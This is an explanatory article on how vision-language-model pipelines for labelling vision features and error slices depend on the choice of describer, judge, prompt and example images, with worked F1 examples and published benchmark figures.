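# How VLM-Based Explanation Pipelines Depend on the Judge Model and the Prompt

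## What a VLM-based explanation pipeline is

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. Researchers use VLMs to explain how other vision systems behave. They collect images that a system treats alike, show them to the VLM, and ask what the images have in common. A large vision model has thousands of internal parts that might each need such an explanation. That is far more than people can check by hand, so researchers often use a second model call to check the explanations and turn its output into a score. The explanation pipeline is the whole process, from choosing the images to publishing the score.

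Suppose an image classifier contains a feature, a number computed for each image, that is high for images of patterned carpet and near zero for the rest. In the photographs where it is highest, a dog is often lying on the carpet, and a VLM that looks at those photographs labels the feature "dog fur". A second call then checks whether the label is right. The classifier is the target model, the VLM that wrote the label is the describer (many papers say explainer), and the model that checks the label is the judge (or scorer). The describer and judge can be the same VLM with different prompts.

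The carpet example is invented, but real pipelines make the same mistake. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) describes features of two VLMs' vision encoders (the part that turns an image into numbers) in two ways. The usual method works from the five images with the strongest response. The other feeds in a blank white image, adds the feature artificially to the encoder's internal activity, and asks the VLM what it sees. For one feature, the usual method produced "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while the blank-image method produced a description of thin, intertwining branches with berries and no bird. The paper then examines the 300 features for which the two descriptions differed most in how well they matched where the feature was active. In Gemma 3, 125 of the 300 changed from a background under the blank-image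 method to an animal under the usual one when heatmaps marked the active regions (the paper prints this as 47.7 percent, but 125 of 300 is 41.7 percent). When masks hid everything else instead, 23 changed. Because the 300 were extreme cases and Gemma 3 itself did the sorting into backgrounds and animals, these counts are weak evidence of how common the error is among features in general.

### From images to a score

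The pipeline starts by running the target model over a dataset, ranking the images by how strongly the feature responds, and keeping only the top few. Ferrando and colleagues kept five per feature, as did *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) and *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), which describe the same pipeline almost word for word. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, went up to 24 and added contrast images on which the feature does not respond. This step discards all the images with a middling response. It also loses where in the image the feature responded, unless someone marks the location, which is needed to tell the carpet from the dog.

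The describer then gets these images with an instruction. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* tells it to complete "this neuron activates for ..." in one short, specific sentence, without hedging. Meissen and colleagues show it one group of images with the pattern and one without, and ask for the single visual concept that separates them, as a short label plus a rationale.

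In Meissen and colleagues' pipeline, the judge's prompt contains the describer's label and a new set of images, but not the rationale. If the rationale mentioned that one of the five photographs shows a carpet and no dog, the judge would not receive that information. An instruction not to hedge also removes information, but at an earlier step, because the describer must output one label even if it rates fur and carpet as equally likely.

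For each new image, the judge returns 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not. It has no access to the feature's activity. The prompt doesn't specify how much of a concept counts as "present", so the judge has to decide, for example, whether a fluffy rug counts as dog fur. A short program compares the judge's labels with the record of which images activated the feature and reduces the comparison to one score. Papers then average that score over hundreds of features, which hides the individual images where the judge's label didn't match the feature's activity.

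### Three uses

Labelling internal features is the use that has been measured most. The features may be single neurons, or units of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a few active units out of many, in the hope that each unit stands for one concept. Ferrando and colleagues' autoencoders had 8,192 units each. People also act on the labels. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) made a classifier more robust by deleting neurons that, according to their descriptions, responded to misleading text in the images. Deleting the "dog fur" feature because of its label would remove a feature that responds to carpet.

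A second use is to find what a classifier's errors have in common. Suppose a pet classifier keeps finding dogs in empty living rooms. Engineers gather the misclassified photographs, group them by appearance, and ask a describer what the images in each group share. If the answer is "rooms with patterned carpet", the engineers would know which training images to add. A judge can then pick out other images that fit the description, and the engineers can check whether the classifier fails more often on those. An early related method ran an ordinary captioning model over clusters of images. According to *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, its captions missed low-level visual similarities, which would include a shared carpet pattern.

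VLMs also explain their own answers. For example, a VLM asked what a dog in an image is lying on might answer "a patterned carpet" and add that the floor shows a repeating floral motif. The judge reads the question, the answer and the explanation, usually with the image, and grades them against a rubric. The rubric is the part of the judge's prompt that states the criteria, the scale and what each grade means. Here the judge's grade is the score, and there is normally no recorded activity to compare it with, so any error in the grade becomes an error in the result.

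### The detection test

For features, the usual check is the detection test, which asks how well a judge can predict the feature's behaviour from the description alone. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, proposed it for text features, on the view that a good explanation should work as a classifier that separates inputs which activate the feature from inputs which do not. Meissen and colleagues carried it over to images. It goes like this:

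1. Set aside images that the describer has not seen, some on which the feature is active and some on which it is silent.
2. Give the judge the description and these images, without saying which are which.
3. Collect a 1 or a 0 for each image.
4. Count how often the 1s fall on the active images.

Suppose there are 20 images, ten active and ten silent. All ten active ones show patterned carpet, and six of those also show a dog. Given the label "dog fur", the judge answers 1 for these six, and also for two dogs on grass among the silent images. Precision is the share of the judge's 1s that land on active images, here 6 of 8, or 0.75. Recall is the share of active images that received a 1, here 6 of 10, or 0.60. F1 combines the two:

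F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

Given the label "patterned carpet", a judge that recognizes visual details well might mark nine of the ten active images and one silent image, which gives a precision, recall and F1 of 0.90.

Precision is low when a label is too broad, and recall is low when it is too narrow. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), Oikarinen, Yan and Weng give the example of a neuron that responds to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "animal" has perfect recall but a precision of only 0.5, while "dog" has perfect precision but a recall of 0.67. They also point out that a common older check, in which people look only at the most strongly activating images and judge whether the label fits, measures only recall. "Dog fur" would do well on this check if most of the top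 images contain a dog.

Meissen and colleagues use equal numbers of active and silent images, up to 100 of each per feature, so that a judge guessing at random scores an F1 of about 0.5. The label "dog fur" scores higher, at 0.67, even though it names the wrong thing.

### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is plausible if it reads as coherent and convincing. It is faithful if it matches what the target model responds to or, for an explanation of an answer, what the image shows. Under Meissen and colleagues' working definition for features, a description is faithful if the images it applies to are the same ones that strongly activate the feature. The label "dog fur" is very plausible because it is short and concrete, and anyone who saw only the top five photographs would probably have written it too.

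Many of the fluent explanations a strong model writes can be unfaithful, though the evidence here comes from text. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested explanations that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. It treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron activates on all and only the strings that refer to a certain concept. Even the explanations with the highest confidence had high error rates.

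The detection test was built to measure faithfulness but does so only partly. Meissen and colleagues work out the score a label gets when it is wrong but correlated with the right one. Let φ be the F1 that the feature would get against its true concept. Let c be the share of images with the true concept that also show the wrong one, and assume for simplicity that the same share of images with the wrong concept also show the true one. If the feature's errors are unrelated to the overlap between the concepts, the wrong label gets an F1 of about c × φ. For a carpet feature with φ = 0.95, in a dataset where c = 0.7, the label "dog fur" scores about 0.67. A feature that loosely tracks dog fur would get the same score. Distinguishing the two cases requires enough images of carpets without dogs and dogs without carpets, and a random draw of test images may contain few of either.

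### Where the design came from

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) was the first large automatic labelling of vision neurons, and it needed no describer or judge. It used a set of images labelled, mostly down to the pixel, for objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. For each unit, it kept the image regions where activation was in the top 0.5 percent and measured their overlap with the labelled regions of each concept. It measured overlap as intersection over union, which is the area that both cover divided by the area that either covers. If a unit's best overlap exceeded 0.04, it named the unit after that concept. The procedure is repeatable, but it cannot find a concept that is missing from the labelled set, as Bau and colleagues pointed out.

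Written descriptions removed that limit. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* trained its method, MILAN, on human descriptions of the top image regions for about 20,000 units, with three people describing each unit. For a new neuron, MILAN searched for a phrase that was likely given that neuron's regions but unlikely for neurons in general, which discourages generic labels. Its errors included calling brass instruments noodle dishes and sometimes describing the surroundings instead of the highlighted region.

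*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used a general-purpose model, GPT-4, both to write explanations of GPT-2 neurons and to score them. GPT-4 read text excerpts on which a neuron was active and wrote an explanation. Then, given only the explanation, it simulated the neuron by predicting the neuron's activity on each piece of a text. The score was the correlation between predicted and real activity. OpenAI released explanations and scores for every neuron in GPT-2 and described the explanations as imperfect.

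Oikarinen and colleagues show that nearly all such evaluations compare two lists, one of how active the unit was on each input and one of whether the concept was there. In *Network Dissection* the second list came from a labelled dataset. In Bills and colleagues' work GPT-4 filled it in, and in the detection test for images a VLM does. (Other ways of scoring the match exist, and they weigh the same mistakes differently.)

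Judges of answers have a separate history. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, built a benchmark to see how closely VLMs, which they call multimodal large language models, agree with people when they grade other models' answers about images. It has 4,414 pairs of an image and an instruction, taken from 14 datasets that range from captioning to mathematics and charts. Six models produced about 17,000 responses, and six of the paper's authors annotated them by hand. The judging comes in three formats:

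- Scoring: the judge gives one response a grade from 1 to 5.
- Pair comparison: the judge picks the better of two responses or declares a tie.
- Batch ranking: the judge puts several responses in order, with no ties.

The judges in that study, GPT-4V among them, are several generations old by now, and the formats are the part worth keeping.

### What moves the number

A score from any of these pipelines may reflect the target model, the description, the judge or the prompt, and the number alone is not enough to tell which. Some features have no simple explanation, and Paulo and colleagues would want a pipeline to score those poorly. Even a correct description can score below 1. Meissen and colleagues tested 14 attributes of synthetic faces, such as eyeglasses or a beard, for which the correct label was known. The correct labels reached an F1 of 88.2 percent, and the pipeline's own labels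 reached 85.2 percent. The researchers attribute the correct labels' shortfall of about 12 points to features that follow their attributes imperfectly, though mistakes by the judge would cause a similar shortfall.

The score also depends on the judge. On text features, Paulo and colleagues got lower scores when they used a smaller model as the scorer. In the carpet example, a judge that is bad at spotting carpet might be given the correct label, "patterned carpet", and mark only five of the ten active images and two silent ones. The F1 would be 0.59, which is lower than the score the better judge gave "dog fur".

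Changing what goes into the prompts can change a score by about as much. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* and *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* both report, apparently from the same early results, that F1 typically rose by about 0.2 when heatmaps of the model's attention accompanied the images. Both the describer and the judge received the heatmaps, so the gain could come from better descriptions, easier judging, or both.

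## Errors in the image descriptions

Mistakes can enter before a judge reads anything, because the describer may misreport what the images show. Take the pet classifier that finds dogs in empty living rooms, and suppose that patterned carpet is the real cause. A describer could get this wrong in several ways:

- It names something absent, such as a dog bed that appears in none of the photographs.
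- It leaves out what matters. "Living rooms with sofas" is true of every photograph but omits the carpet.
- It picks a word of the wrong breadth. "Textured surfaces" also covers brick walls, which cause no errors, while "red Persian rugs" leaves out the blue and grey carpets.
- It names something that accompanies the cause, such as the coffee tables that often stand on the carpets.

Some of these errors are easier to catch than others. None of the failure images contains a dog bed, so a competent judge would mark them 0 and the dog bed label would score very low. The exception is when the judge makes the same mistake as the describer, which a later section covers. "Living rooms with sofas" also fits many rooms that the classifier handles well, so its precision would be low. "Coffee tables" could score fairly well, as "dog fur" did for the carpet feature. An engineer who believed that label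 would add photographs of coffee tables to the training set, which might help a little by accident, since some of the tables would stand on patterned carpet.

### How often strong models misread images

The clearest recent figures on these errors are for counting. Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Give the Model a Finger*, asked nine VLMs to count objects and reply with a single number. On photographs of 2 to 10 objects, the share of exact answers ranged from 58.9 percent for Grok 4.5 to 92.2 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On photographs of 8 to 80 objects, it ranged from 11 to 52 percent, and the models tended to count too few. Clean images were easier for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which was right on all 50 test images of dots on a white background but on only 52 percent of the crowded photographs. The models ran at low reasoning effort. Asking Grok 4.5 to think step by step raised its share of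 exact answers on the small counts to 76.7 percent, so part of the error comes from the prompt.

Models also count objects poorly in video. In *CountVideoBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact count for 27.6 percent of videos and GPT-5.4 for 25.7 percent, even though the benchmark uses one class of object and the objects stay still. A miscount does no harm for most labels, but it matters when the number of objects is what the images have in common, as with a feature that responds to pairs of objects.

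A single rate for invented objects is harder to give because benchmarks test for them in different ways. *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026) tests models on several images at once, which is the case closest to a describer's work. The 29 models averaged 36.1 percent accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, both from 2025, scored highest, at 64.4 and 63.1 percent. The benchmark is deliberately adversarial, so models may invent fewer objects when given a neutral instruction.

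*HalluCXR* (2026) reports hallucination rates of 71.1 percent for GPT-5.1 and 71.2 percent for Gemini 3 Flash on chest X-rays. These rates are a poor guide to photographs of living rooms, because a keyword matcher counted the hallucinations and chest X-rays are specialist images. Older tests, such as the CHAIR metric from 2018, checked the objects in a caption against a list of what the image contained. Their published rates are now of historical interest, because they come from models that few people would still choose to describe images.

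A describer also leaves out details that it could report if asked. *CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared how well VLMs answer multiple-choice questions about an image with how well a text-only model answers them from the VLM's caption, using 657 images with about 50 questions each. Scores were 9.2 to 16.4 percent lower from captions than from images for the strong proprietary models, and 11 to 32.4 percent lower for the open models. Two models about 1 percent apart on standard image-question benchmarks could differ by as much as 32 percent on captions, so those benchmarks are a weak basis for choosing a describer.

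The questions cover spatial relations, among other things. In the robotics part of the benchmark, which tests spatial understanding, perception and task cues, the loss for open models exceeded 40 percent. That figure doesn't separate errors about position from other errors.

*Query-Dependent Use of Generated Descriptions for Reliable Visual Question Answering* (2026) tested four models by asking each one questions about an image with the model's own caption next to it. In all four, the caption raised accuracy on questions about the whole scene but lowered it on questions about details, including some that the model had answered correctly without the caption. A description may therefore be reliable when it calls the scene a living room but unreliable about the pattern on the floor.

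### Pipelines that describe failures

An error slice is a group of images with a shared trait on which a model fails unusually often. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) finds and names such slices without using a model to describe the images. It represents images and phrases as points in the same space, looks for clusters of errors and picks the phrase closest to each cluster. In a test across 1,235 settings where the slice was already known, it found 36 percent of the slices and produced the slice's exact name in 35 percent of settings. Few later pipelines have had such a large test against known answers.

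*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) explains the mistakes of object detectors, which draw a box around each object they find, such as a car. A detector may box something that isn't a car, miss a car, or place the box badly. For each mistake, the pipeline crops the region in question and a wider region around it. A VLM called LLaVA answers set questions about these crops, such as what the main object is, what the weather and lighting are like, and whether anything blocks the view. GPT-3.5, which receives only text, generates up to ten follow-up questions for LLaVA and writes an explanation of the mistake. A filter then keeps up to 80 percent of the explanations, choosing those closest to the slice's average, and GPT-3.5 summarises them.

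The set questions influence the explanations because they mention lighting for every mistake, whether or not it matters. The paper's supplement prints explanations for eight people whom a detector missed, and five of these explanations mention dim light or darkness. Some of these mentions are surely right, since one of the images shows a scene at night. But the pipeline does not describe the people whom the detector found, and dim light might be just as common among them. The filter may also discard a correct explanation for being unusual.

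Six experts who had not worked on the project tried the tool and rated its explanations on a five-point scale. They were positive overall, though two found that explanations could be superficial. Such ratings mostly measure whether an explanation is plausible, because the experts had no known cause to compare it with. When the researchers examined the low-rated explanations, they found that the pipeline explained very small detections poorly. For example, it attributed one group of tiny false "chair" detections to confusion with things like fabric, spheres and wigs. Adding the detection's size to the prompt didn't fix this.

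A retraining test gives firmer but indirect evidence. For eight slices of a person detector, the researchers searched the training set for similar images and trained the detector a little longer on them. Its mean average precision, a standard accuracy measure for detectors, rose from 0.754 to 0.785 when they searched with the written descriptions, and to 0.788 when they searched with the slice's images. Extra training on the original data lowered it to 0.727. The descriptions were good enough to find similar scenes, but they could still be wrong about why the detector failed.

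In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) cluster test images by similarity, paste ten images from a cluster into a collage, and ask GPT-5 mini what the images have in common, in at most five words with the most important first. The prompt asks for factors that might mislead a classifier and gives examples such as lighting, backgrounds and angle. Because the clusters contain correctly classified images as well as errors, the description can be true of the cluster but unrelated to the errors.

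This design can miss important problems with the images. In one cluster of military vehicles, the classifier was right on only 44 percent of images, compared with at least 79 percent in every other cluster. Nearly all the images came from one low-quality video, but GPT-5 mini's five words for the cluster were "silhouette, color, angle, background, lighting". These words omit the poor video quality, and three of them repeat examples from the prompt. They are also too broad, since every photograph has an angle and a background. The model can identify this kind of problem, since its description of a cluster of dog photographs included low resolution and blur.

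The researchers checked the leading words for most of the dog clusters by hand. Depending on the word, 79 to 100 percent of the images showed what it named. This check can reveal properties that aren't in the images, but it can't show that a named property causes errors. The researchers therefore also ran a test with known causes. They added blur, rain, snow or black areas to the dog photographs, which lowered the classifier's accuracy from 90 to 38 percent. The pipeline sorted the images into three clusters and largely named the right disturbances. But for the cluster that combined motion blur with blacked-out areas, GPT-5 mini added "indoor", which the researchers did not find consistently in the images.

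*LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) tests each explanation against the classifier's errors. It retrieves captions that fit the correctly classified images better than the misclassified ones, and a text-only model uses these captions to propose causes of the errors. It then splits the images by each proposed cause and compares error rates. For X-rays of collapsed lungs, the classifier's accuracy was about 98 percent when a chest tube was present and 31 percent when it was not. Chest tubes are used to treat collapsed lungs, so the classifier had learned to rely on something that accompanies the condition. A word that appears in captions out of habit but is irrelevant to the errors would probably fail this test, because the error rate would be about the same with and without it.

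The captions limit which causes the text model can propose. On a dataset of bird images whose backgrounds mislead the classifier, the researchers replaced captions from BLIP, an older captioning model, with captions from GPT-4o. After they used the proposed causes to repair the classifier, its accuracy on the worst group of images was 93.1 percent, compared with 91.4 percent using BLIP's captions. The gain is small, perhaps because almost any captioner will mention an ocean or a forest. On chest X-rays, real radiology reports worked better than descriptions by specialised VLMs.

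### Why a text-only stage cannot recover a lost detail

In VISLIX and LADDER, the model that writes the final explanation never sees an image. Suppose two photographs get the caption "a living room with a sofa", and one shows patterned carpet while the other shows bare boards. The text-only model receives the same input for both, so it has no way to tell them apart. Information theory has a general form of this, the data processing inequality. Let X be the image, C its caption and S the summary. If S depends on X only through C, then

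I(X; S) ≤ I(X; C)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A better second model can make fuller use of the caption, but it can't get past this limit. The follow-up questions in VISLIX help because they add to C, provided that GPT-3.5 thinks of asking about the floor.

*Latent-Lens* (2026) gives examples from counting. The VLM often passed a single wrong digit to the small language model, such as 1 for two objects or 7 for eight. The small model received only this answer, so it could not correct the error.

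A text-only model can guess even when the image description lacks the answer. Yang and colleagues gave their model empty captions and let it reply that the caption did not contain the answer. It did so 92.6 percent of the time and guessed in the remaining cases. Such guesses rely on what rooms or dogs are usually like, so they may be wrong for unusual images, which are often the ones that classifiers get wrong.

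The text stage can also introduce errors when the image descriptions are right. In one VISLIX slice of a dog detector's errors, most of the individual explanations were sound. They often described a detection that covered only part of the dog, with a towel, couch or pillow nearby. But the summary attributed the errors to the detector mistaking towels, pillows and furniture for parts of a dog. Yan and colleagues think partial detection and occlusion are likelier causes, and suspect that GPT-3.5 connected the facts wrongly. They could trace the mistake to the summary step because the pipeline keeps the individual explanations, which isn't possible when the only output is five words from a collage.

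### When a summary cancels errors

Summarising over many images helps if the describer's errors are independent. Suppose every image shows the true cause, the describer has a 60 percent chance of mentioning it for each image, and the summary keeps whatever appears in more than half of the descriptions. The true cause then gets into the summary about 76 percent of the time with 20 images and more than 99 percent of the time with 200.

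The describer may also have a bias that affects a whole slice at once. If it never describes floors in a certain style of room, it will miss the carpet in every photograph of such rooms. If this happens in 40 percent of slices and the describer always mentions the carpet in the others, the true cause gets into the summary 60 percent of the time, whether there are 20 images or 200.

False mentions work in a similar way. Take 20 photographs in which the pet classifier found a dog that wasn't there. All of them show patterned carpet in normal light. The describer misses the carpet in 40 percent of them and wrongly mentions low light in half. If the two mistakes are unrelated, the descriptions will on average divide like this:

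| What the description mentions | Images |
|---|---|
| Patterned carpet and low light | 6 |
| Patterned carpet only | 6 |
| Low light only | 4 |
| Neither | 4 |

Of the 20 descriptions, 12 mention carpet and 10 mention low light. A text model that read them all would probably write something like "the classifier fails in dimly lit rooms with patterned carpet". The part about lighting is wrong, but nothing in the descriptions shows that. Filtering out the four descriptions that mention neither would make the error more convincing, because low light would then appear in 10 of 16. A summary limited to one cause might well name low light instead of carpet. Even when the description errors are independent, low light appears at least as often as carpet in about 31 percent of such sets of 20.

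The ten false mentions of low light remain in the summary because they all use the same words, which is more likely when the prompt always includes a question about lighting. If they had been of ten different things, such as a mirror in one image and a shadow in another, each would have appeared once and the summary would probably have left them out. More images would not help, since about half of the descriptions would still mention low light.

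The engineers could find the mistake by running the same describer on living room images that the classifier got right. If half of the resulting descriptions also mention low light, lighting does not explain the failures.

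## Which images the describer sees and how they are laid out

The describer's prompt can also directly include the comparison between images that a classifier got wrong and images that it got right. The prompt contains images as well as words, so its designer has to decide how many images to include, how strongly the feature should respond to them, how to arrange them, and what to show for contrast. Meissen and colleagues varied each of these choices and measured the effect on the detection score.

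The study used three datasets: computer-rendered faces, small patches from microscope slides of head and neck tumours, and satellite images of ten European countries. The features were sparse-autoencoder units, 512 of them for the faces. GPT-4.1 labelled the features in all three datasets, and Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, wrote a second set of labels for the faces. GPT-4.1 judged all the labels, and a different judge might have ranked the choices differently. The study is a workshop paper and none of its datasets contains ordinary photographs, so the direction of its results is more likely to carry over than the exact figures.

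Some of the differences it reports are small enough to be chance. The researchers repeated the scoring five times on the faces, with a new draw of test images each time, and the average F1 had a standard deviation of 0.33 percentage points. For two settings with five runs each, the smallest difference that would be statistically significant is then

2.78 × √2 × 0.33 / √5 ≈ 0.6 points

The equivalent threshold is 0.9 points for the slides and 0.5 for the satellite images. These thresholds assume that each published figure averages five runs, which the paper doesn't state. If each figure comes from one run, the thresholds rise to about 1.3 points for the faces, 2.0 for the slides and 1.1 for the satellite images. The higher thresholds seem safer, because what looks like the same default setting scores 60.9 percent on faces in one comparison and 59.9 in another. Even these omit any variation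 from the choice of images the describer saw, because the researchers redrew only the test images.

### How many images

GPT-4.1's labels for the face features had an average F1 of 48.2 percent with one example image. Four images raised this to 57.0, eight to 59.3 and 24 to 60.9. The average F1 rose from 64.3 to 68.1 percent for the slides and from 63.4 to 69.7 for the satellite images. In all three datasets, most of the gain came with the first eight images.

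The score of 48.2 percent is below the roughly 50 percent that guessing would get, probably because the paper's F1 averages two values, one for finding the active images and one for finding the silent ones. For the label "Old Wooden Interior Background", for example, the paper reports a precision of 0.76, a recall of 0.55 and an F1 of 0.43, whereas the ordinary formula would give an F1 of 0.64. All three reported figures fit this kind of averaging if the judge marked about a tenth of the active images and none of the silent ones. A label that is much too narrow can therefore score below 50 percent, and a describer that has seen only one example can easily write such a label.

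The carpet feature shows why the gains shrink. Suppose 60 percent of the images that activate it also show a dog. With one random example, the describer has a 60 percent chance of seeing a dog, which would leave it little reason to prefer "patterned carpet" to "dog fur". The chance that every example shows a dog falls to 13 percent with four examples and to less than 2 percent with eight. One photograph of a carpet without a dog rules out "dog fur", provided that the describer notices, so further images add little.

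This works only if the examples are a fair sample of the active images. If the pipeline picks the images with the strongest responses, and 95 percent of those contain a dog, eight examples will all show a dog 66 percent of the time, and 24 examples will all show one 29 percent of the time.

### Why the strongest responses can mislead

Many pipelines show the describer only the images with the very strongest response. Meissen and colleagues compared this with random draws from wider ranges of the active images. These are the F1 scores, in percent, with GPT-4.1 as the describer:

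| Images shown to the describer | Faces | Slides | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, from the top 90% of active images | 59.3 | 68.8 | 70.8 |
| Random, from the top 60% | 61.2 | 69.9 | 70.8 |
| Random, from the top 50% | 62.0 | 69.5 | 71.2 |
| Random, from the top 20% | 65.0 | 68.3 | 69.7 |
| Random, from the top 10% | 64.9 | 68.3 | 67.9 |
| The very strongest only | 64.1 | 63.6 | 65.0 |

On the slides, the differences among the random draws are within the stricter noise threshold. Using only the very strongest images lowers the score by 4.7 points compared with a random draw from the top tenth, which exceeds that threshold. On the satellite images, the drop is 2.9 points.

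For example, one slide feature responds to hypochromasia, where tissue has taken up less stain than usual and looks pale. The images with the strongest response can be empty slides, since glass with no tissue has taken up no stain. A describer that sees only blank glass may well write "empty slide", and the judge would then mark the pale tissue in the test set as lacking the concept. The researchers also point out that the strongest images tend to resemble each other, which makes it harder to find what the active images as a whole have in common. They tested an earlier method that takes the strongest images and keeps those most similar to one another. It scored 63.5 percent on the slides and 64.5 percent on the satellite images, about the same as taking the extremes.

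The faces behave differently because a program rendered them under controlled conditions, so few of the images that produce the strongest responses are outliers. Among the faces, a stronger response mostly means a clearer example.

Other studies found partly similar results. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) found that examples from the top tenth of responses worked better than examples spread over the whole range. This is compatible with the slide result, because a random draw from the top tenth covers a much wider range than the top five images. However, the study shares several authors with the Meissen study, so it is not fully independent evidence. Its describer also read only text.

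In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o explain neurons in LLaVA, an open VLM. They showed it either five of a neuron's top 20 samples or five random ones from the full set of about 23,000. As in OpenAI's work on GPT-2, they scored each explanation by the correlation between the neuron's real and predicted activity, in this case across the parts of an image. For neurons that respond to images, the score was 0.160 with top samples and 0.140 with random ones. However, the test samples also came from the top 20, so the score wouldn't penalize a label that fits only the strongest activations. Many of the random samples presumably didn't activate the neuron at all, so we can't use the comparison to learn about the middle of the activation range.

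Two older works looked beyond the most strongly activating images. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) describes a case where a bias the model was known to have learned appeared in images with a middling response but not in those with the strongest. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) varied how much of the activation range was used to label 100 units of an image classifier. The results suggested that a unit may recognise different concepts at different activation levels, in which case a single label from the top images would be incomplete.

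*Letting the neural code speak* (2026) used computer models of individual visual neurons in monkeys to search 1.2 million photographs for those that raise each neuron's activity most and those that suppress it most. Many of these neurons respond in a graded way in both directions, so the images that raise activity most cover only half of what the neurons encode. The same could be true of ordinary neurons in a vision model, but it matters less for sparse-autoencoder units, which are at zero for most images.

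### Grids and separate images

A describer can receive its examples as separate images or arranged in grids. On the faces, two grids, one of active and one of silent images, scored 59.9 percent, compared with 56.1 for separate images in alternating order. Separate images did better on the other datasets, scoring 69.6 percent on the slides and 71.1 on the satellite images, compared with 67.9 and 69.4 for two grids. Every gap except the one on the slides exceeds the stricter noise thresholds.

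Meissen and colleagues think the cause is how the datasets are composed. The rendered faces all line up, so glasses appear at the same place in every tile and are easy to compare across a grid. Satellite images don't line up this way. Loss of detail probably isn't the cause. The largest grid was eight images wide and three high, with each image 256 pixels square, for a total of 2,048 by 768 pixels. According to the paper, that is exactly the largest picture GPT-4.1 accepts without shrinking it.

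The wording may also play a part, because each layout had its own prompt. The prompt for separate images describes the target concept as "present on the left and missing on the right", although separate images have no left or right. It also includes an instruction to focus on the most noticeable change between two images, which suits a matched pair but not two unrelated photographs. A small model might handle these instructions worse than a large one, and Qwen3-VL-8B did drop more on the faces, from 59.0 to 50.5 percent. These figures don't show how much of the effect comes from the layout and how much from the wording.

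Studies of other tasks mostly suggest that grids hurt performance. In *VOILA* (2025), a test of visual analogies, GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL performed about 40 percent worse when given a collage instead of a sequence of images. *VOILA* suggests limited resolution as the cause, and a model with a more flexible way of handling large images showed a smaller gap. *HRScene* (2025) used grids of ten by ten pictures. Printing a number under each picture raised the score of Qwen2-VL 72B from 3.17 to 18.33, while adding white gaps between the pictures raised it only to 5.17, so much of the difficulty was apparently in keeping track of which picture was which. A judge that must return a 1 or a 0 for each picture can't avoid this problem, but a describer partly can, because it only has to name what the pictures share.

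These models are now old, but *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (2026) included recent ones and found that packing more tiles into one image never raised the recall of small objects. A crowded grid could therefore hide the concept when a feature responds to something small, such as an earring. The shape of the grid can matter too. *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?* (2026) found that horizontal strips of three or four frames worked better than square grids. The paper's explanation is that a strip follows the order of time, but a describer's examples have no order, so they wouldn't benefit in this way.

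Marking the active region also changes what the describer sees. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o five indoor photographs and got the explanation "things related to indoor settings or rooms". When they made the inactive parts of the same photographs less visible, the explanation became "things related to lamps". They show only two such cases, which aren't enough to measure how often marking helps.

### Contrast images

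Even a good set of active images may have more than one thing in common. Contrast images, on which the feature is inactive, can rule out some of these shared properties. If one photograph in twenty shows a dog, 24 random inactive images will include at least one dog about 71 percent of the time, and a dog in an inactive image is evidence against "dog fur". If the active image shows a dog on carpet, a photograph of a similar dog on bare boards would be a more targeted choice. It would be even better to edit the original photograph, replacing only the carpet with bare boards. Such an edited image is called a counterfactual.

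Meissen and colleagues made counterfactuals by changing the target model's representation of an image, the list of numbers that it computes for that image. Let z be this list, v the direction in which the feature's response grows, a the present response and a* the desired one. The new representation is

z* = z + v × (a* − a) / ‖v‖²

This changes the response to exactly a* and leaves everything at right angles to v alone. An image generator then turns z* back into a picture. For the faces and satellite images, the researchers trained their own generators, which took about three and a half days on four A100 processors. For the slides they used a public one. They also tried real look-alikes, by computing z* and retrieving the existing image closest to it. They measured closeness in two ways, by the whole representation and by the responses of all the features. These are the F1 scores in percent:

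| Contrast images | Faces (GPT-4.1) | Faces (Qwen3-VL-8B) | Slides (GPT-4.1) | Satellite (GPT-4.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 52.9 | 67.8 | 67.3 |
| Random | 65.9 | 66.9 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
| Look-alikes, by representation | 59.7 | 59.0 | 63.4 | 61.8 |
| Look-alikes, by feature responses | 58.6 | 58.7 | 64.1 | 61.7 |
| Counterfactuals | 67.2 | 64.7 | 60.5 | 65.2 |

Counterfactuals gave the best labels on the faces with GPT-4.1, but they beat random images by only 1.3 points, which is right at the stricter threshold. Many face features concern something a generator can add or remove, such as glasses or a hat. The rest of the face stays roughly the same, so the describer can see what changed.

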